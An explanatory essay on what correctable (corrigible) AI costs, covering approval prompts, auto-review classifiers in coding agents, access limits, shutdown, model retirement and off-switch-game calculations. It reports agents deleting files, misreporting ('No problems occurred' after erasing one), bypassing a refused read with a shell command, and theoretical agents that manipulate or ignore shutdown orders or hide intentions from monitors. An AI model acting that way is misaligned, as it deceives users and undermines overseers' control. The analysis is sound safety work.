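# What Correctable AI Costs, and Whether Competition Selects Against It

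## What is correctable AI, and how could correctability cost anything?

An AI system is correctable if authorised people can stop, change and overrule it, and it does not resist or work around them. Researchers usually call this property corrigibility. It matters for safety because developers make mistakes and need to be able to fix them. It may also matter commercially, because a system that waits for people can get less done than one that does not.

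A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read files, run commands and edit code on its user's computer. Suppose a programmer asks one to tidy up a project and goes to lunch for an hour. Five minutes in, the agent finds a folder of what look like old database backups and stops to ask whether it may delete them. Nobody answers for 55 minutes. If the whole job needed 30 minutes, it now ends 25 minutes after the programmer gets back instead of 30 minutes before. But if the folder held the only copy of a customer database, the delay did much less harm than deleting it would have.

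Such losses do happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Deletion accounted for 39% of the 207 reports that showed confirmed harm or a working attack, and 40% of cases with a known outcome ended in total or partial permanent loss. These reports cannot show how often agents misuse files, since few people report the times an agent deletes the right ones. The paper also describes the opposite problem, in which frequent approval prompts stall the agent and users respond by approving everything unread or turning the prompts off.

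Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can already choose whether to approve its actions themselves. In Manual mode, the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second model reviews the actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

### Two definitions and six behaviours

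*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual definition, which has four requirements. A correctable agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the breakage. Finally, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself, and any new agents it builds must be correctable too.

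They expected this to be hard, and their reason is also the most basic account of how correctability could cost something. An agent that maximises a score, and can reason about its own situation, expects a lower score if someone switches it off. One remedy is to pay it for shutting down: it earns its normal score while nobody presses the button and a fixed payment for stopping when somebody does. The difficulty is in setting the payment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent expects 10 points from carrying on, that the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5, and that by spending one point on persuasion it can cut that probability to 0.1. If shutdown pays 2, leaving the programmers alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, while persuading them is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. The agent does better by persuading them. If shutdown pays 20, it does better by provoking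 them: spending a point to raise the probability to 0.9 yields 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, against 15 for doing nothing. A payment of exactly 10 removes both incentives in this toy case, but none of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined demonstrably met all their requirements. (A later model, the off-switch game, reaches a friendlier result for an agent that is unsure what people want.)

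Paul Christiano (2017), in a post also called *Corrigibility*, uses the word much more broadly. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed about the AI's behaviour, make better decisions, and keep effective control of his resources. Respecting an off-switch is one narrow case of this. He is also more hopeful. He thinks an agent that serves its overseer's short-term preferences will turn off because the overseer prefers it to, without a carefully balanced incentive. If he is right, correctability and usefulness both come largely from serving those preferences, and the cost of correctability might be small. He grants that a disposition learned in training may not be robust.

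Both accounts treat correctability as a single disposition. In a working product it comes apart into six behaviours, and an agent can have some of them without the others:

- Asking permission before acting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this always for irreversible actions, such as deleting files or sending emails, and generally not for reversible ones, such as reading files.
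- Asking clarifying questions when the user's wishes are unclear. In a forum thread for the coding tool Cursor, *Agent deletes critical files without confirmation*, a user had asked whether any changes were unneeded and could go. The agent took the question as an order and deleted database dumps.
- Accepting interruption and shutdown, including halfway through a job.
- Accepting modification, such as new instructions, retraining or replacement.
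- Keeping people informed. Arbital, an online reference work, adds that the agent must not obscure its thought processes. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent announced "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.
- Staying within granted access. Mistral's coding agent asks for confirmation before it touches anything outside its working directory, unless the user has approved all actions in advance. Zhong and colleagues found cases in which an agent, refused a file through its ordinary reading tool, read the same file with a shell command.

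These behaviours hold an agent back in different ways. Asking permission and obeying a stop are both forms of deference, which means leaving a decision to a person. But an agent that asks has to wait for an answer even when nothing is wrong, while an agent that is ready to stop loses no time until somebody stops it. Staying inside one folder adds no delay while the person is away at lunch, but it may rule out some jobs altogether.

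### Who holds the power to correct

Soares and colleagues had "the programmers" in mind as the people who would correct an AI. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research outline from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the broader phrase "appropriately authenticated humans", which doesn't specify who authenticates them. For a commercial system there are at least four candidates: the user, the organisation that deploys the system, the developer and the state.

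*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a hospital example in which the user and the deploying organisation hold different powers. A radiologist who spots a false positive can override the system for that patient. A governance committee can restrict the system to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. None of them needs the developer's help. In Claude Code, the developer also holds a power. The user picks the permission mode, a company's administrator can disable auto mode for all staff, and Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its servers. The state tends to act indirectly, by requiring others to hold such powers. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight, including the ability to intervene in a system and to override or disregard its outputs.

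A buyer may want one of these parties, but not another, to have the power to correct a system. A hospital could insist that its radiologists can overrule the system and its managers can suspend it, and still refuse a product that the seller can disable remotely. Asking whether buyers want correctable AI is therefore of little use without specifying who does the correcting. The parties can also conflict. One example in the discussion under Christiano's post is an AI that enforces a treaty between two sides. Neither side can have the power to correct it, because that side could then release itself from the treaty. One commenter proposed giving the power to a judiciary, which raises the question of how to construct the judiciary.

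### In the loop and on the loop

A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) makes a similar distinction between intervening inside the decision cycle and monitoring from outside it. The coding agent in Manual mode has a human in the loop. When it runs without approval prompts, it has a human on the loop if the programmer is watching the screen, and neither if the programmer is away.

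On-the-loop oversight is attractive because it scales: the watcher need not approve each step. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) also lists operational efficiency as a benefit. Almost all the practitioners quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described in-the-loop oversight as today's default, and many expected to move to on-the-loop oversight as confidence grew. The exception was a defence case, in which national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions however good the technology gets. Individual users seem to be making the same shift. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on Anthropic's usage data, new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

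This drift can still leave people with some control. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that human oversight, in the strict sense, is a form of being on the loop, in which somebody has the job of monitoring the system and intervenes when there is reason to. It matters more whether that person can still change the outcome. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent asking only after an irreversible action offers "notification rather than control".

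This suggests a way around the lunch problem. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user commits them, so the agent can keep working and the programmer can review the deletions afterwards. The programmer can still correct the agent, without most of the waiting. This works because a filesystem can undo a deletion, but it wouldn't work for a leaked password because, as they note, nobody can unread it.

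### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safer system compared with a less safe one. It may come from correctability or from other safety features, such as refusing dangerous requests. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post that draws on his work at OpenAI, Jan Leike separates three kinds. A performance tax is the ability a model loses relative to an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the researchers' time, computing and paid human feedback that go into alignment. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a raw model into a sufficiently aligned one. For InstructGPT, the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model that the company trained to follow instructions, Leike guessed that the development tax was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. The delay was about nine months, and he estimated three months for later models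 because the team could reuse its data and code.

Leike also expresses the performance tax as the percentage of extra computation the safer model needs in use to recover the lost performance. Suppose the developer makes up the loss by having the model produce several answers and keeping the best. Always producing two answers doubles the computation, which is a 100% tax. More generally, producing n answers on a fraction f of tasks adds f × (n − 1) times the original computation. Four answers on a tenth of tasks add 0.1 × 3, or 30%. Leike's post gives 40% because it multiplies 4 by 10%, which includes the answer the model would have produced anyway. Applied to the two-answer case, the same method would give 200% instead of his 100%.

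This conversion assumes that extra computation can make up for whatever safety took away, but no amount of extra sampling makes a programmer who is at lunch answer. A developer can instead replace the programmer's judgement with computation, as in auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode uses a small number of extra tokens (the units of text that a model processes) for each action. This removes most of the delay but also some of the deference, because the user can still stop the agent but no longer approves each step.

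Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, considers similar costs by comparing a system with its rivals. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if its developer can finish it not much later. Leike's time-to-deployment tax weakens date-competitiveness, and his development tax weakens cost-competitiveness. The wait over lunch weakens performance-competitiveness, because Kokotajlo counts speed as part of performance. An agent that sits idle for most of an hour is less performance-competitive than one that does not, even if the model is equally able, costs the same and came out on the same day.

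How much each kind matters depends on the form the competition takes. In Kokotajlo's scenario of a sudden takeoff, one system improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer, so months of safety training could lose the race. In his scenario of a gradual economic takeover, performance and cost decide the outcome and dates hardly matter, so the effects of small daily frictions such as permission prompts would add up over decades.

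### Two opposed expectations

Many people who think about these costs expect competition to eliminate correctability. Leike argues that if several companies have roughly equal models and one incurs a performance tax on some task, customers who care about that task have a reason to leave, and those who use the model through a programming interface can do so easily. He thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He calls this only a correlation, and the measures concerned what the model would draw, not whether anyone could correct it. Kokotajlo's more general worry is that among many unaligned systems, at least one will cut corners that the aligned ones will not. He adds that the gains from doing so may be small, in which case they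 would matter only if competition on cost and performance were very intense.

The contrary expectation is that correctability helps make a product worth buying. Leike's post also reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size, and that human evaluators preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The performance tax was negative because raw models are hard to steer. This is good evidence that customers value a model that does as they ask. It is much weaker evidence about shutdown or retraining, which customers were not choosing between. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) makes a similar case for agents. Letting a person review and steer the work is meant to improve the result and save effort overall, partly because the person knows things about the task that the agent does not.

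Some users want to be asked. In another Cursor thread, *Agents deleting files outside workspace without confirmation?*, a customer complained that deletions skipped a protection setting. The reply confirmed the bug and pointed to a different setting that makes the agent ask before deleting any file. But another participant wondered why anyone would expect a permission box after telling the agent what to do. Anthropic's change of default is just as ambiguous. The company removed routine prompts that users were approving 97% of the time. This looks like competition weakening a safeguard, but Anthropic defended the change by saying that its classifier catches more dangerous commands than people do.

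Buyers' demand for correctability depends largely on who bears the loss when an agent acts without asking. A programmer who could lose backups has a good reason to accept the delay of a confirmation prompt. A buyer has less reason to accept it when the agent might damage a stranger's system, because the buyer saves the waiting time while the stranger bears the loss. Demand from buyers could therefore preserve the deletion prompt but do very little to preserve a developer's power to retrain or withdraw the model.

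## Which parts of correctability are expensive?

The evidence largely supports the view that, of the six behaviours, asking permission before each action is the expensive one, although limits on an agent's access can be expensive too. Accepting shutdown seems to add almost nothing to day-to-day running costs until somebody uses it, but it may add a cost in training.

| Behaviour | When the cost falls | Who mainly pays | Evidence |
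|---|---|---|---|
| Asking permission | At every prompt | The user | Approval rates, detection tests, output of users who stopped approving each action |
| Asking clarifying questions | When the agent asks | The user | Indirect: gains from details that users volunteer |
| Accepting interruption and shutdown | In training, then at each stop | The developer, then the user | Cost of redirecting agents and restoring saved work; a theoretical argument about training |
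| Accepting modification | When the model changes | The developer and its customers | Code changes after model retirements |
| Keeping people informed | Throughout each job | The deploying organisation and whoever reads the records | No cost figures |
| Staying within granted access | Whenever a limit blocks an action | The deploying organisation | Success rates and spending under restrictions |

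### Approving every action

Approval takes the user's attention and, if the user is away, delays the work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) timed people without a software background as they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The 34 who approved every action spent 142 seconds on average. Another 44 used a model that let eight of the actions through and referred the other ten to them, and they spent 120 seconds. Removing almost half the prompts saved only about 16% of the time because people spent longer on each remaining prompt (12 seconds instead of 8).

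Everyone in this study was at the screen, so it doesn't measure the time agents spend waiting for approval, which is probably the larger burden for long jobs. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes much the same problem as the lunch example, but there seems to be no published measurement of this waiting time.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. At these rates, a user reads about 33 prompts for each one they reject, but only two or three plans for each rejected plan. Plans also tend to come before the work starts, when the user is likely to be at the keyboard. This suggests that the burden comes from asking about each action, rather than from asking at all.

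The 97% figure doesn't show that users approve carelessly, since most commands are presumably harmless. It also doesn't show that they trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working.

Many users avoid the work of approving each action by giving up the safeguard. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Of the 290 reports of mishandled files that Zhong and colleagues collected, 80 involved automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files.

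### How well people catch dangerous commands

Anthropic's main evidence for replacing the human approver is a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

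The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. Extra prompts can therefore make the earlier safeguard weaker as well as slower.

Anthropic reports that, in real use, users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for merging). It also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

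Anthropic ran or commissioned these tests of a product it sells. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to worry about a bad command than a programmer whose database could be damaged. The adopters chose auto mode themselves and may already have been heavier users or had work better suited to it, so the 25% does not isolate the effect of permission prompts. Pull requests also measure the quantity of submitted work rather than its value. In the comparison of flagged sessions, users again chose their mode, and a model did the grading. That comparison also gives no harm rate for ordinary sessions.

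Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. Those asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the ones that went beyond the assigned task. But Yan described each action in plain language, and seven of the 18 overreached, while Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command among many routine ones. Yan's actions also included some that were hardly dangerous, such as buying $12 of travel insurance without being asked, which some participants may have wanted. Still, the gap suggests that the 13.6% reflects the kind of prompt Anthropic's testers saw and not a fixed limit on human review. Fewer, clearer prompts might help reviewers catch more bad actions in less time.

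### How a classifier replaces the approver

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the replacement. The agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because users can review those edits through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve a command, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain malicious instructions. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reconsiders with longer reasoning.

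The second check prevents most of the needless interruptions but also lets more harmful actions through. In a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real work, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two checks together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, adding the second check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

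When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so the job usually goes on. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the process if it is running without an interface.

OpenAI has made a similar change in Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from the company's internal use in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where they needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but the automatic reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. The agent found another way forward in four of the rejected cases, and the other three reached the user.

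The computation that replaces the user's attention costs money. In a forum thread called *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer complains that the reviewer accounts for far more turns than the models the customer had selected. Anthropic has stopped charging its subscribers for the classifier, so it now pays for that part itself. A seller has good reason to do this if the safeguard lets customers run longer jobs, but little reason if they would happily do without it.

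### Does the classifier preserve correctability?

One can argue that users keep their authority when a classifier replaces manual approval, because that approval was often nominal. A reviewer who catches one dangerous command in 20 has little control. The classifier compares every action it reviews with what the user has asked for, and is instructed to treat anything the agent adds on its own initiative as unauthorised. The user can still interrupt the agent, return to Manual mode or add rules about what to block.

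The opposing argument is that removing the approval prompts also removes the person's judgement. In the lunch example, the programmer may know that a folder of old-looking backups holds the only copy of a customer database. If nobody mentioned this in the conversation, the classifier can't take it into account. It can enforce only the wishes it finds in the user's messages, whereas a person who sees the prompt can supply a missing fact or change their mind. The classifier also gives the developer more control over what the agent may do, since Anthropic writes the default rules and the fixed part of the classifier's instructions.

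Both companies acknowledge part of this objection. Anthropic says that for someone who carefully reviews every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Employees had refused some of its 52 overreaching actions, so attentive people do catch things that the classifier misses. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

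The objection seems right about irreversible actions, where the prompt was the last chance for a person to overrule the agent. Using the classifier there gives up some correctability but, on Anthropic's evidence, reduces accidents. This may well be a good trade for a user who would have approved everything anyway, but it is a worse one for a careful user in charge of something valuable. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still starts in Manual mode.

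### Staying within granted access

Access limits rule out some jobs and can make others more expensive. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, three times each, with and without the kind of restrictions companies impose. Under the strictest policy, the agents could reach only approved websites, write only to a small part of the filesystem and use no administrator powers. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167%.

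Part of this loss was unavoidable, because seven of the tasks required something the policy forbade. On the other 82, success fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points. The losses were concentrated in 32 tasks where the restrictions broke the benchmark's standard solution. Average success on those tasks dropped from 70.3% to 54.5%, while on the remaining 50 it barely changed. Agents rarely gave up when they met a restriction. On two tasks that the researchers ran 100 times each under restrictions, the median cost roughly tripled, mostly because the agent rebuilt its tools from source code or looked for substitute data.

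The operating system enforced these limits without telling the agents about them. An agent that knew its limits and reported early that it needed more access might waste less, so part of the rise in cost may come from how the researchers imposed the policy. Even an agent that willingly respected its limits could not complete the seven impossible tasks.

An organisation that restricts an agent to a sandbox will see some jobs fail, but its staff will have fewer approval prompts to answer. In OpenAI's sample, 93% of actions needed no approval because they stayed inside the sandbox.

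### Clarifying questions and keeping people informed

Clarifying questions add no expense on jobs where the agent doesn't ask any. The best evidence of their benefit is indirect. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 165 web tasks in *When Users Change Their Mind*. In one version, they left a necessary detail out of the request and supplied it partway through. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 13% without the detail to 55% with it. The agent produced about 8% more text and took one fewer action on average.

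This probably overstates the value of a typical question, since the researchers chose details that the agent needed. We also learn little from it about how much asking delays the work, because the simulated user volunteered the detail and the agent never had to wait for it. A useful measurement, which doesn't seem to exist, would include questions with obvious answers and users who were away from their desks.

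The cost of keeping people informed is similarly unclear. OpenAI says in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that it keeps telemetry (automatic records of activity) to explain what its coding agents do, but doesn't say how much this costs. Storing a list of commands is probably cheap, but paying someone to read and understand it is not. As agents produce more work, reading the records could become the larger expense.

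### Accepting interruption and shutdown

Zou and colleagues' experiment also gives some idea of how much extra work an interruption causes. When a new detail arrived midway through a task, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, but the agents produced 3% to 44% more text. So an agent can usually incorporate a new instruction without starting again, although some models use much more computation to do so. The researchers did not ask the agents to shut down.

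Stopping an agent partway through a task can waste unfinished work. Developers can limit the loss by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the files and the running program that the agent can later resume from. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint in about 11 milliseconds, while the language model is generating text anyway, and restores one in about 2 milliseconds. Two existing systems took roughly a second to save a checkpoint and half a second to restore one.

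Dong and colleagues wanted fast checkpoints so that agents could try many approaches and back out of the bad ones. In that use, saving and restoring took 39–51% of the total time on existing systems and 1–2% on theirs. An agent that only needs to resume after an occasional stop would restore far less often, so even the older systems should add little time. However, *ACRFence* (2026) notes that restoring a checkpoint cannot undo effects outside the machine.

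Someone may also have to do the agent's work while it is off. Nobody seems to have measured what it costs to keep staff or a second AI system ready to take over. For a hospital or a bank, this could easily exceed the cost of the checkpoints.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) presents the strongest challenge to the idea that the ability to shut down an AI has no downside until someone uses it. He discusses a method that trains agents to be neutral about how long they run, so that they have no reason to resist being turned off. Cullen and colleagues, who invented the method, reported near-optimal usefulness in small grid games where agents collect coins, but they compared each agent only with the best possible result for a game of the same length.

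Suppose, with invented numbers, a short game offers one coin, but an agent can press a button to delay its shutdown and collect ten instead. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets ten. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. It still scores 100% for usefulness, because it always collects every coin available in the time it has. Thorstad concludes that the method carries a high alignment tax, which grows as the longer game becomes more valuable.

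If Thorstad is right, this kind of shutdown acceptance reduces performance even when nobody wants to stop the agent. But the loss arises only where the agent can extend its own running time, and its operators could often extend it instead. His argument also concerns one experimental method in toy environments. It shows that shutdown acceptance could cause a standing loss, but not whether it does in any product on sale.

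### Accepting modification

A model that accepts replacement causes no delay until its developer replaces it. Much of the cost then falls on customers who have built software around the old model. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied public code changes that moved applications off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These were ordinary retirements, but replacing an unsafe model would leave customers with much the same work.

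Most applications needed little work. Those that only sent prompts to a model needed a median of six added lines of code. Applications in which the model used tools needed 63, and those built on a fine-tuned model, which the customer had trained further on its own data, needed 693. The last figure is based on only 62 changes, and in a smaller sample checked by hand, both tool-using and fine-tuned applications needed several hundred lines. To protect themselves, some customers added a layer of software that can switch between models, which took a median of 164 lines.

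Kim estimates that customers made 82% of the changes after the old model's shutdown date, though not all of those applications had visibly broken. Longer notice seems to help. The share made after shutdown was 89% for Anthropic's retirements, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI service that gave a year's notice. That service required customers to rewrite their code, which may also have encouraged them to plan.

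Counting lines of code leaves out the work of checking that the new model does the job as well as the old one. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, describes forced migrations roughly every 12 months that affect every product built on the retired model. Yet only 4.5% of the changes in Kim's data mention a test suite for comparing the models' output, and only 11% add any test or evaluation code. Most customers either test elsewhere or skip testing and discover the problems later, and there are no published figures for the cost of either.

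Developers choose when to replace a model, and they seem to lose little business by doing so. Only 8% of the changes that named a new model switched to a different provider. A developer's willingness to replace a model therefore depends less on the total cost of replacement than on how much of that cost its customers will accept.

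## When is it worth asking a person first?

Asking permission always takes time, so an agent should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth the wait. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the simplest model of this choice.

### The off-switch game

A machine can take an action worth U to a person. Its goal is to make U as large as possible, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it (yielding U) or switch the machine off (yielding 0). The person knows U but can't give the machine a full list of their preferences in advance.

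A machine that decides alone will act if the expected value E[U] is positive and switch itself off if not, so it can expect max(E[U], 0). A perfect reviewer lets through exactly the good actions, so asking one is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from asking is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The value of asking first is never negative, because the reviewer could match the machine's own best choice by approving everything or refusing everything. It is positive whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. The machine then has a reason to leave its off-switch alone, and nobody has to balance a reward for shutting down, which the earlier proposal examined by Soares and colleagues required.

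In the game, acting without asking and disabling the off-switch are the same move. But a coding agent can run without approval prompts and still stop when its user tells it to. Most of the drawbacks below come from asking first.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. A perfect reviewer approves the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so asking first has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, a gain of 5.

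Real reviewers miss things, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for this by giving the reviewer some probability of choosing wrongly, which can differ between good and bad actions. (The formula in the main theorem has a misprint in its last term, but the proof has the correct version.) If the reviewer approves every good action and stops a bad one with probability q, asking is worth 9 − 5 × (1 − q) = 4 + 5q, which is 5q more than acting without asking.

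Now suppose we deduct 1 for each question to account for the reviewer's attention and the delay. Asking is then worthwhile only if q is above 0.2. The paid testers in Anthropic's study stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Asking them would give a gain of 0.68, which is less than the deduction of 1, so it would not be worthwhile. The company's classifier stopped 89%, so asking it would give a gain of 4.45 and would be worthwhile. If the reviewer is at lunch and the delay raises the deduction above 5, even a perfect reviewer is not worth waiting for.

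The risk of the action matters as much as the quality of the reviewer. If only 1% of actions were bad, a perfect reviewer would add 0.5, which is less than the 1 lost by asking, so the machine should not ask. The reviewer would also add 0.5 if a bad action lost 5 instead of 50, perhaps because the user could undo most of the damage. This supports the common advice to ask about irreversible actions and not about reversible ones. The gain is largest when acting and doing nothing have the same expected value. In this example, that happens when one action in six is bad, and a perfect reviewer then adds about 8.3.

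Reviewers can also refuse good actions. If they do so with probability r, asking loses a further 9r. This helps explain why Anthropic's classifier makes a second check before it blocks anything, even though that lets more harmful actions through. At the error rates Anthropic reported, the quick first check alone gains about 3.9 in the example, and both checks together gain about 4.1. If only 1% of actions were bad, the first check alone would lose about 0.4, while both together would still gain about 0.4. In these figures, a wrongly blocked action counts as entirely lost, although in practice the agent often finds another way to do the job.

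The example also treats each question separately, so it overstates the value of asking often. With approval fatigue like that of Anthropic's testers, the gain from a question would fall from about 0.85 early in a session to about 0.25 after 50 or more prompts. The drawbacks of asking a question therefore include making the reviewer less attentive to later ones.

### When the harm falls on someone else

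In the off-switch game, U counts only the interests of the person the machine serves. Suppose a firm runs the agent and bears only 10 of the 50 lost when an action goes wrong, while strangers bear the other 40. Acting without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the firm, and asking adds 0.1 × 10 × q = q. If each question costs 1, the firm will skip it even when q is 0.89, though asking would gain society as a whole 4.45 before that cost.

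| Reviewer | Chance of stopping a bad action | Net gain to society from asking | Net gain to the firm from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 0.136 | −0.32 | −0.86 |
| Anthropic's classifier | 0.89 | 3.45 | −0.11 |
| Perfect reviewer | 1 | 4 | 0 |

A better reviewer doesn't solve this problem, since even a perfect one only lets the firm break even. The firm may also take actions that nobody should take without review. If a fifth of actions were bad, acting without review would leave society worse off by 2 on average but would still earn the firm 6.

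However, the firm could change its decision without being fully liable. With the 89% reviewer, it would start asking once it bore about 11.2 of the 50. It would also ask, without bearing any more of the loss, if the cost of a question fell to 0.8. The argument is strongest where questions are expensive and the victims have no contract with the firm and no practical way to claim compensation.

### How unsure should the machine be?

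The calculations so far assume that the machine has the correct odds of an action being bad. If it wrongly estimates that only 1% of its actions are bad, it calculates a gain of at most 0.5 from asking and acts without asking, although the true gain from a good reviewer might be 4.45. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct.

An obvious way to strengthen a machine's incentive to wait for a person is to make it less sure of itself than the evidence warrants. In their simulations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more unsure strengthened its incentive to wait but eventually reduced that value, and the loss was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from. They conclude that building systems people can switch off probably reduces the value of those systems, but the exaggerated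 doubt is what causes the loss in the simulations. A machine with accurate beliefs and a competent reviewer loses no value by waiting if asking takes no time or effort.

The reviewer's competence also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off-switch. But this reasoning is uncomfortable when applied to adults, because a machine has a reason to overrule any overseer it expects to make mistakes. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows how easily this happens. If the person mistakenly orders a shutdown 10% of the time, and the machine's model includes that error rate, the machine may do better by sometimes ignoring the order.

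They also extend the game to many rounds. Suppose a machine has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad one, and the person tells it to shut down. Shutting down would end the game with 99 rounds left, so the machine stays on and proposes the other action. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this case, because a shutdown order then means nothing the machine could do is worth doing.

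Shorter and simpler proposals reduce the reviewer's mistakes but require more questions. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks before it picks up each mug or rinses each plate. It would hardly ever do anything unwanted, but it would be too annoying to use. They suggest that a robot that asks only when it is unsure, and still stops when told to, may be the better assistant even though it fails the game's strict test of correctability.

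In a reply to the off-switch game that MIRI's *New paper* summarises, Ryan Carey argues that shutdown should work under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module, and not depend on the machine having the right beliefs about everything it values. The most efficient policy is to ask only when the expected gain outweighs the burden of asking, but that policy relies on estimates that people may need to correct. A fixed rule, such as always asking before deleting a database, leads to some unnecessary questions but still works when the machine is confidently wrong.

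### What a question tells the reviewer

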